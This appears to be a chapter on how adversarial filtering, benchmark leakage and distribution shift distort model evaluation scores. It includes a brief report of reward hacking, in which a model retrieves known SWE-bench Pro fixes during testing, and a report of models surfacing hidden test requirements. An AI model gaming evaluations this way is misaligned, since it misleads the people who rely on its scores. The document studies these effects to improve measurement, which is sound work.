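Language researchers had already seen a filtered test quickly become easy. In *SWAG* (2018), a model must choose what happens next in a video from four written endings, three of them machine-written. The wrong endings were selected to fool four simple models that relied mainly on style. The best models at the time scored below 60%, but BERT, a stronger language model, soon reached 86%, close to the human score of 88%.

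*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT's score was a poor measure of common sense. BERT still scored 75% when it was given only the endings, without the preceding events. The machine-written endings evidently had a recognizable style that the simple models had not detected.

Zellers and colleagues then built a harder test, HellaSwag, with BERT-Large as the reference model. They repeatedly trained BERT-Large on part of the data and replaced the wrong endings it easily recognized in the rest. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time. BERT-Large scored highest among the models, at 47.3%, even though the test had been filtered against it.

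The formula doesn't predict this, because it describes dropping questions that a fixed model answers correctly. Zellers and colleagues instead rewrote the questions and retrained the model each time. People then replaced machine-written endings that sounded realistic, which made the test easier for BERT too. On the questions about videos, BERT-Large scored 25.5% before these human checks and 51.7% on the final test. The choice of reference model still mattered. Before any human checks, BERT-Large scored about 41% on questions from how-to articles when it was the reference model, but 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was.

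AFLite, a method introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), drops examples instead of rewriting them. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a reference model on a small part of the data, and use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of these lists, and have each one predict the labels of examples it didn't train on.
3. Remove the examples that the classifiers most often get right.
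4. Repeat until few easy examples remain or the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, using three reference models in turn. The table gives accuracy after training and testing on each version of the data. The random subset controls for the smaller amount of training data.

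| | All data | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

(The ESIM model in the first row used different word representations from the one that did the filtering.)

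The three models keep the same order throughout, but the gaps between them depend on the reference model. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on all the data, by 9.6 when BERT is the reference model and by 5.6 when RoBERTa is. BERT's lead over ESIM is largest, at 13.2 points, when ESIM is the reference model. A model's lead on a filtered set is therefore a poor measure of how much better it is at the task.

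### The penalty for resembling the reference model

Three models are too few to show whether filtering changes rankings. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared 18 language models on four tasks, using each model in turn as the reference model. They filtered only the test data, and the models they scored had been fine-tuned separately from the ones they used for filtering.

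Stronger reference models produced harder test sets, but the ranking changed with the choice of reference model. When a model had started from the same pretrained network as the reference model, it almost always fell in rank, often by several places, and never rose.

Phang and colleagues suggest noise as one possible reason for the unstable rankings. On one task with three labels, most models scored 80–90% on the full test set. After filtering with the strongest model, they all scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank. But noise would sometimes move a middle-ranked model up, so it doesn't explain why models that shared a pretrained network with the reference model fell so consistently.

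A similar penalty appears when people write questions to fool a model. For the second and third rounds of ANLI, the dataset with the V-shaped trend described earlier, people wrote examples that RoBERTa-large got wrong. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly below it. A model that lacked the ability would score at chance, so RoBERTa-large's score partly reflects its role in selecting the examples. Phang and colleagues caution that they had too few such datasets to draw a firm conclusion.

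A network may not be at a disadvantage on a filtered test set just because its design is similar to the filtering model's. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet with EfficientNet-B7, that network remained the best of eight, and the small EfficientNet-B0 rose from last place to sixth. The two networks share a design but may not make the same errors, and the training images had also been filtered.

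Filtering also raises the share of doubtful labels. If 3.3% of the pool is mislabeled, as Northcutt and colleagues estimate, up to 14% of the labels could be wrong after filtering against a model with 76% accuracy, and up to 33% after filtering against one with 90% accuracy. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on the examples left by stronger reference models, but couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Any of the three could explain why human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering.

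### Humanity's Last Exam

The same problem affects newer tests of language models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects for *Humanity's Last Exam* because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests. The organizers first tested each proposed question on several of the best models then available and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate training then gave feedback, and organizers and experts approved the final questions.

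The first scores were below 10% for DeepSeek R1 and for models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on an early version with 3,000 questions (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% for Grok-4, a later model, and describes a version with 2,158 text-only questions. Newer models have since replaced Grok-4, so its score shouldn't be read as the current best.

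The early scores showed that experts could still write thousands of questions with checkable answers that the best models missed. A low score was most informative for a model not used in the screening, because it showed that the model shared many of the screening models' gaps. But the scores did not show what share of expert questions the models could answer. The screening models would score near zero on the remaining questions whether they had answered 20% or 80% of all proposed questions correctly.

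Later progress is ambiguous for the same reason. If a new model answers every question the screening models could answer and 25% of the screened questions, it would answer 40% of all proposed questions in the first case and 85% in the second, a gain over the screening models of 20 points or only 5. The share of rejected questions would help distinguish the two cases, though contributors who knew about the screening probably avoided questions they expected the models to answer.

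Small differences between near-zero scores also mean little. In the version that *ReThinker* describes, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. If each had five options, random guessing on those questions alone would give an overall score of almost 5%.

Screening also affects measures of overconfidence. Phan and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for all models, meaning that the models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy. Suppose a screening model states 80% confidence on some of the proposed questions and gets 80% of them right. Its confidence is accurate for that group as a whole, but on the questions that remain after screening, it is still 80% confident and almost always wrong. The calibration error is real for the remaining questions, but it doesn't show how overconfident the models are on expert questions in general.

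### Comparing with an unfiltered sample

To find out how much of a bend comes from filtering, one can compare the filtered set with the pool it came from:

1. Find out which models did the filtering, in which versions, and by what rule.
2. Mark them on the plot, along with any models built from the same pretrained networks, and leave all of these out of the fit.
3. Draw a random sample from the pool before filtering, and give it the same human review and labeling as the filtered set.
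4. Score every model on this sample, and plot these scores against in-distribution accuracy to see the trend without the filter.
5. Plot filtered accuracy against accuracy on the sample, and compare the points with the curve for ordered models.

If the trend in step 4 is straight and only the filtered set shows a bend at the reference model's accuracy, the filter is the likely cause. If the trend also bends in the unfiltered sample, the bend probably has another cause, such as a spurious cue. With several reference models, *r* in the formula is the share of the pool that at least one of them got right, so the bend can lie above the best model's accuracy.

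The human review in step 3 matters because filtering is often only part of the selection. For ImageNet-A's dragonflies, people kept 80 of the 1,452 images on the shortlist. A random sample of the original downloads would also contain blurred photographs and images with several objects, making it hard to isolate the filter's effect.

If the designers saved the discarded examples, a developer can also compute each model's accuracy on the full pool by weighting its accuracy on the kept and discarded examples by their shares of the pool. If the filter kept 24% of the pool, a model that is right on 17% of the kept examples and all of the discarded ones has a pool accuracy of 0.24 × 17% + 0.76 × 100% = 80%.

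The discarded examples are often no longer available. In that case, a developer can fit the trend using only models that are above the bend and unrelated to the reference model, and check a sample of labels by hand. This can help compare new models on examples that older ones found hard. To predict accuracy in use, the developer still needs data that was not selected based on a model's errors.

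## Reading language-model scores on benchmarks that may have leaked

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This contamination raises a model's score, whereas filtering a test set against the model lowers it. To detect contamination, researchers write fresh questions of the same kind and compare the model's score on them with its score on the old benchmark. On the usual scatter plot, the old benchmark serves as the in-distribution test set and the fresh one as the shifted test set.

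### How memorized answers move a model off the line

Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of the questions and has memorized the answers to a random share *m* of them. It gets all the memorized questions right, along with a share *s* of the rest, so

old accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

A model that can solve 60% of the questions on an old benchmark and has memorized the answers to 30% scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% on it, but 60% on an equally hard fresh one. Memorization moves the model 12 percentage points to the right on the plot, below the line for uncontaminated models.

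If every model has memorized the same share, the points still form a line:

fresh accuracy = (old accuracy − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 30%, a model that can solve 60% of the problems scores 72% on the old benchmark, and one that can solve 80% scores 86%. The models keep their order, and plotting fresh scores against old ones gives a line with a slope of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If that line is known, the old score still predicts the fresh one.

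When leakage differs across models, old accuracy tracks fresh accuracy less closely. A model that can solve 70% of the questions and has memorized none scores 70% on the old benchmark, 2 points below the contaminated model that can solve only 60%. Suppose that across many models, *s* averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and *m* independently averages 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The R² between old and fresh accuracy is then only about 0.53.

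The same leak also adds less to a stronger model's score. Memorizing 30% of the questions adds 12 points for a model that could otherwise solve 60% of them, but only 1.5 points for one that could solve 95%. A small gap between scores on old and fresh questions is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never saw the old ones.

The formula overstates the gain if models mostly memorize questions they could have solved anyway, which may be common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for equivalents of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They found that easier problems were more likely to have an equivalent.

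### GSM1k, a matched test from 2024

The best-known test using newly written problems is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it compared. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested the leading models of mid-2024 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems they commissioned.

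To match GSM8K's difficulty, Zhang and colleagues showed each writer three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and asked for a new one that took as many. The writers used no language models. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the problem was discarded if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. Zhang and colleagues then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

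They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

The second check is imprecise because it involved so few people. The difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so GSM1k could be slightly harder or noticeably easier. The third check is also weak, because models that old solve very few word problems of any kind. But several of the Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which also suggests that the new problems aren't harder.

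The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no gap. A model could have a gap and still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters.

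Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. The arithmetic above supports this, because memorized answers can add little to the score of a model that already solves most questions.

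To test whether memorization caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself, which fits the Kendall's τ of 0.29 better. If 0.36 is the correlation, differences in probability account for only about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by gap size.

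Some models also didn't fit the pattern. The Llemma models assigned the questions high probability but had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with feedback on each step of its solutions, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on the benchmark.

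### Newer evidence on coding, mathematics and general knowledge

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares coding scores on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE with scores on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder as well as less familiar, so the drops alone don't show how much the models had memorized. The models kept their order, but two are too few to establish a linear relationship between original and changed scores.

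For mathematics and general knowledge, the study measured leakage directly instead of writing fresh questions. It gave four base models (models without later training as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after answering. Another test question counted as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which appeared in its input. The table gives the share of leaked questions for six of the 20 benchmarks.

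| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

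Leakage this unequal could easily scatter models' scores around a trend line. To estimate its effect, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated every score with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The averages of DeepSeek and Hy3 fell by less than 2 points.

This adjustment overcorrects, because it also removes credit for leaked questions the model could have solved without help. The model in the first example, which can solve 60% and has memorized 30%, would get 42%, while its accuracy on the unleaked questions alone is the correct 60%. ERNIE's adjusted GSM8K score is 17.2%, but all of that comes from the 19.9% of questions that didn't count as leaked, so it got about 86% of those right. Its original score was 91.2%, so the leak may have added only about 5 points, unless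 ERNIE had also memorized questions that it didn't write out. A fresh test could settle how much the leak added.

### Leaked problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark in which a model must fix 500 real problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two faults in the benchmark.

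Some benchmark problems have faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

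The second fault is leakage. OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to find out what they remembered. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem text. This shows that all three had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

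Faulty tests and leaked fixes can reinforce each other. Faulty tests alone should lower most models' scores by similar amounts, which leaves the trend fairly intact. But a model that has seen the original fix may pass because it knows a detail that the hidden tests require and the problem description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned such a detail, a required parameter, along with the software version that introduced it. If some models have seen more fixes than others, faulty tests increase the scatter around the trend.

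OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks there. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation because of faulty tasks, not leaks. A review with AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

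By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, and the one the agents chose most often for 4.1%. Models may also pass broken tasks because they guess the unstated requirements or have memorized the original fix.

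Models may even find the fix during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. Blocking internet access and hiding the project's history would make this much harder, but removing leaked problems from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

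### Telling leakage from its rivals

A model can score lower on fresh questions even if it hasn't memorized the old ones, and it can have an unfair advantage on both sets. For each possible cause, the table lists an observation that would point to it.

| Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Leaked questions | The model reproduces test questions, answers or hidden test rules that its input doesn't contain |
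| Harder fresh test | People, and models trained before the old benchmark appeared, also do worse on the fresh test |
| Training on the task format | The model's lead disappears when the same questions appear in another format, or when all models get the same practice |
| Tuning to a public leaderboard | The chosen version of a model has a larger gap than versions the developer rejected, without signs of memorized questions |

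Kimi K3.1 Pro provides an example of the first observation. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, is to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that, when asked to list its instructions, the model included four vocal ranges that only the hidden tests specify. During normal work, it mentioned possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the older Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so some matches may be wrong.

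Training on the task format means using data that resembles the test without containing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models. With the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. After every model was trained on the same additional data, either multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or math problems, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

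To check whether memorized questions explained the lead, the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the same questions listed the options and the model had to pick one, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized content should have helped in both formats, so the lead probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions. The researchers didn't change the format of GSM8K, so the result doesn't rule out leaked questions there.

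Unlike leakage, practice with multiple-choice questions improves a model's scores on old and fresh ones alike, so the model moves up along the line instead of off it. Its old score is still a good predictor of its score on fresh questions in the same format, but may overstate how well it answers questions without a list of options.

Tuning to a leaderboard can create a gap between a model's scores on the benchmark and on new questions, even if no test question enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated scoring on the same held-out test as one way for test information to reach a model. If a developer scores 100 versions with the same true accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions and keeps the best, luck alone adds about 3 points to the score. The gain is smaller if the versions make similar mistakes. Luck in a single selection can't easily explain an 8-point gap, though repeated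 rounds of tuning might. Zhang and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, which could be due to tuning or leaked questions.

### Writing a matched test and fitting the line

To measure how far leakage or tuning has raised a model's score, one can compare it with models that could not have seen the old benchmark:

1. Write fresh questions under the old benchmark's instructions, matching topic, number of steps, answer format and rules for accepting answers. Don't screen them against current models, which would bend the trend.
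2. Have people who wrote neither set solve random samples of both under the same conditions.
3. Score models trained before the old benchmark appeared on both sets, and fit a line to their results.
4. Score each later model on both sets, and measure its vertical distance from the line.
5. For models well below the line, look for the observations in the table to identify the cause.
6. Keep the fresh questions private, and hold some back for later checks.

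Suppose that, among older models, a score of 72% on the old benchmark normally goes with 69% on the fresh one, because the fresh questions are slightly harder. A later model that scores 72% on the old benchmark and 60% on the fresh one is 9 points below the expected 69%. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A shortfall of only 3 points could be due to chance.

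Step 3 is often the hardest, since suitable models are scarce and usually weak. Zhang and colleagues found only two, and a developer can't reliably extend a line through two low scores to a model that scores 80%. The developer could instead use newer models with public training data, after searching that data for the old questions. If there are still too few models, the developer has to use the human results to judge whether the fresh questions are harder.

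A search for leaked test questions must cover more than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

A matched fresh test can miss this kind of leakage. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed in reworded questions at the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. New questions written to resemble MuSR would probably have become easier too, so the model's two scores could stay on the usual line while both overstated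 its general reasoning ability.

A third test of the same skill, with a different style of question, can help detect this. If a model improves on the old benchmark and its matched copy but not on the third test, it has probably learned the benchmark's kind of question rather than the broader skill. The third test must be neither too hard nor too easy for the models. Spiesberger and colleagues saw no improvement on detective puzzles after the MuSR training, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on them, so the puzzles might not have revealed a real gain.

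## Diagnosing the kind of shift before deployment

Before deployment, a developer usually has labeled in-distribution data and unlabeled inputs from the new setting. The developer can use the new inputs to detect a change, but several kinds of shift can produce exactly the same inputs.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

In the earlier influenza example, 5% of patients have influenza. Of those, 80% have a fever, as do 10% of other patients, so 13.5% of all patients have a fever. Suppose a new clinic records only whether each patient has a fever, and 31% do. Influenza may have spread to 30% of patients, which would be a label-proportion shift. Or other clinics may be sending their feverish patients there, which would be a covariate shift because a patient with a fever would be no more likely to have influenza than before. The table compares two models in these two cases.

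| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy if influenza has spread | Accuracy if the clinic attracts feverish patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts influenza for everyone with a fever | 89.5% | 87% | 77% |
| Predicts "no influenza" for everyone | 95% | 70% | 90% |

The models' ranking reverses between the two scenarios. No method can identify the better model from the unlabeled data, because 31% of patients have a fever in both scenarios.

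Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's shifted accuracy only if further assumptions leave just one possible P(*Y* | *X*) for the new data. In their example with two overlapping normal distributions, a method that is correct under covariate shift is wrong under label-proportion shift, and vice versa. The two methods give the same answer for a threshold exactly halfway between two classes that were equally common in training, although the paper states that they differ for every classifier. This exception doesn't help a developer who needs a method that works for any classifier.

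Knowing that the shift is a covariate shift may not be enough either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny distance and the new inputs at even multiples. All the training labels are 0. The two sets of inputs are so close together that a simple classifier can barely separate them, but they have no input in common. The new labels could therefore be all 0 or all 1 without any input changing its label. A classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

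In another of their examples, reweighting the training data to match the new inputs can either help or harm. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, which gives a 10% error rate. If the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, this classifier predicts 0 for all of them, while one fitted to the reweighted data predicts 1. Reweighting therefore lowers the error rate from 100% to 0% if the new labels are still 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they have changed to 0.

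According to Ben-David and colleagues, a model can learn reliably from old labels and new inputs if the old and new inputs are close together and one classifier of the chosen type does well on both. Assuming covariate shift doesn't remove the need for either condition. A developer can estimate how close the inputs are from unlabeled data, but needs new labels to confirm that such a classifier exists. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be unlabeled.

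These are worst cases, and real shifts are often more regular. Each practical method relies on an assumption about that regularity.

| Method | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box shift estimation | The inputs within each class stay the same |
| Weighting by a domain classifier | The same input keeps the same label probabilities, and every kind of new input also occurs in the old data |
| Average thresholded confidence | The confidence threshold that matches accuracy on the old data also matches it on the new data |
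| Agreement on the line | Agreement between models follows the same line as their accuracy |
| Sparse joint shift | Only the label and a few features shift, and the other features keep their relation to these |
| Entropic projection alignment | One model could do well on both datasets, and the statistics it matches capture how models differ |

### What a domain classifier can show

The domain classifier that DISDE uses to weight examples can also detect a change in the inputs. If the developer trains and tests it on equal numbers of old and new inputs, held-out accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the inputs have changed. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the standard error is 1.6 points, so 55% would be strong evidence of a change. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the classifier may have missed a subtle difference, and the labels may have changed even if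 the inputs haven't.

A domain classifier, which is trained to tell old data from new, can't measure how much a shift will hurt a model's accuracy. If a new hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, the classifier could separate those X-rays from the old ones with 100% accuracy, even though the diagnostic models may ignore that corner. The developer can check whether they do by adding the name to old X-rays and counting how many of the models' predictions change.

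In Lee's supply-chain tasks, similar input changes had very different effects on accuracy. Lee measured the change in each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Five tasks each averaged 0.50, but their accuracy changed by 0.2 to 11.9 points. The other three each averaged 0.86, and their accuracy changed by 8.7 to 63.4 points. The averages are probably identical because the tasks in each group use the same inputs to predict different labels. If so, no measure of the inputs alone could have separated the harmless cases from the serious ones.

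Lee classifies the four of the eight tasks with the largest positive values in the accuracy-change column as having concept shift as well as covariate shift. A change in the inputs or class proportions could also produce such values, so the classification is not an independent diagnosis.

### Confidence and agreement between models

Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data from its confidence, using a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of old examples. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, then measures the share of new inputs that exceed it. If that share is 78%, the estimated accuracy is 78%. In tests on image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it fails when a model is confidently wrong. For example, a model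 that recognizes cows by the grass around them might confidently label a camel in a meadow as a cow.

Comparing two models' predictions on the new inputs bounds their accuracies without any assumption about the shift. When the models give different answers, at most one can be right, so if they disagree on 20% of the inputs, their accuracies differ by at most 20 points and average at most 90%. If they disagree on only 2%, choosing the less accurate one lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, even under concept shift.

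Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use many such pairs to test for an accuracy trend without new labels. For each pair of neural networks, they measure agreement, the share of inputs for which both predict the same label, on the old and the new inputs. They then plot one against the other on the probit scale, with one point per pair. They report three properties:

- When the accuracy trend is strong, with an R² of at least 0.95, the agreement trend is also strong.
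- When both trends are strong, their lines have almost the same slope and offset.
- When the accuracy trend is weak, with an R² of at most 0.75, the agreement trend is also weak.

Baek and colleagues chose these thresholds only to sort the eight shifts in their main comparison, so they aren't general cut-offs. The table's last column gives their average error in predicting each network's shifted accuracy from agreement.

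| Shifted test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.3 |
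| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |

The simplest way to predict shifted accuracy is to fit the line to agreement and apply it to accuracy. For fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an offset of −0.239. For a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy (1.28 on the probit scale), this line predicts a shifted accuracy of 80.9%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, predicts 80.0%. The errors in the table come from a more elaborate version that also uses each network's agreement with the others and needs at least three networks.

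The accuracy trend requires a shift to affect models of similar accuracy in similar ways, so a weak agreement trend is a warning. If pairs that agree equally often on old inputs agree at very different rates on new ones, the shift has changed some models' predictions much more than others', and their accuracies have probably diverged too. But small test sets or a narrow range of models can also weaken the agreement trend. The 190 pairs formed from 20 networks provide far less evidence than 190 independent points would.

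A strong agreement trend can't rule out concept shift, because agreement doesn't depend on the labels. If new annotators swapped the two labels of a binary test set, every pair of models would agree as often as before, but an accuracy of 80% would become 20% and the accuracy trend would turn negative. Networks that all rely on the same spurious cue could also keep agreeing after the cue's relationship to the label reverses, while making the same mistakes.

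CIFAR-10.2 may be a mild example of changed labeling. Its agreement trend is almost perfectly straight but significantly steeper than its accuracy trend. For a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% shifted accuracy, while the accuracy line predicts 75.7%. Different annotators labeled this set, so a change in convention or more labeling mistakes might explain the gap, though Baek and colleagues don't identify the cause.

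The method also works for fewer kinds of models than the accuracy trend does. For random forests, nearest neighbors and other models that aren't neural networks, the slope and offset of the two lines didn't match. But a developer doesn't need many separately trained networks, because checkpoints from a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### Methods for joint changes in inputs and labels

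Some methods allow the inputs and class proportions to change together, within limits. In 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed sparse joint shift. They assume that the label and a small set of features *S* may shift in any way, but that

P(other features | *S*, *Y*)

stays the same. If *S* is empty, this is a label-proportion shift. A covariate shift driven by a few features is also a special case.

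Under this assumption, unlabeled inputs can be enough to identify the shift, but only if the other features carry enough information about the label and *S*. In a disease dataset, for example, the symptoms at each age must differ enough between sick and healthy people for a change in either group to show up in the inputs. This condition can fail if more than half of the features may shift.

Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, reweights the old data to make its inputs resemble the new ones, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It then estimates shifted accuracy from the weighted data. In a simulated COVID-19 shift, the share of positive cases rose from 40% in both age groups to 80% among older people and 50% among younger people. SEES correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated an accuracy drop of 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5. Black-box shift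 estimation put the drop at 26.3 points, and a method that assumes covariate shift put it at 1.6.

That simulation satisfied the assumption by design. On real differences between states and years, the typical error of the better version of SEES was 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the same two competing methods. The other version of SEES did slightly worse than black-box shift estimation on insurance data. Errors tended to grow when more features shifted along with the label.

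*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) instead reweights the old data as little as possible so that chosen statistics match those of the new inputs. It divides each feature, and the model's prediction, into 10 bins and matches the share of examples in every bin. For example, if people over 60 make up 20% of the old data and 50% of the new, matching that share alone would multiply their weight by 2.5 and everyone else's by 0.625.

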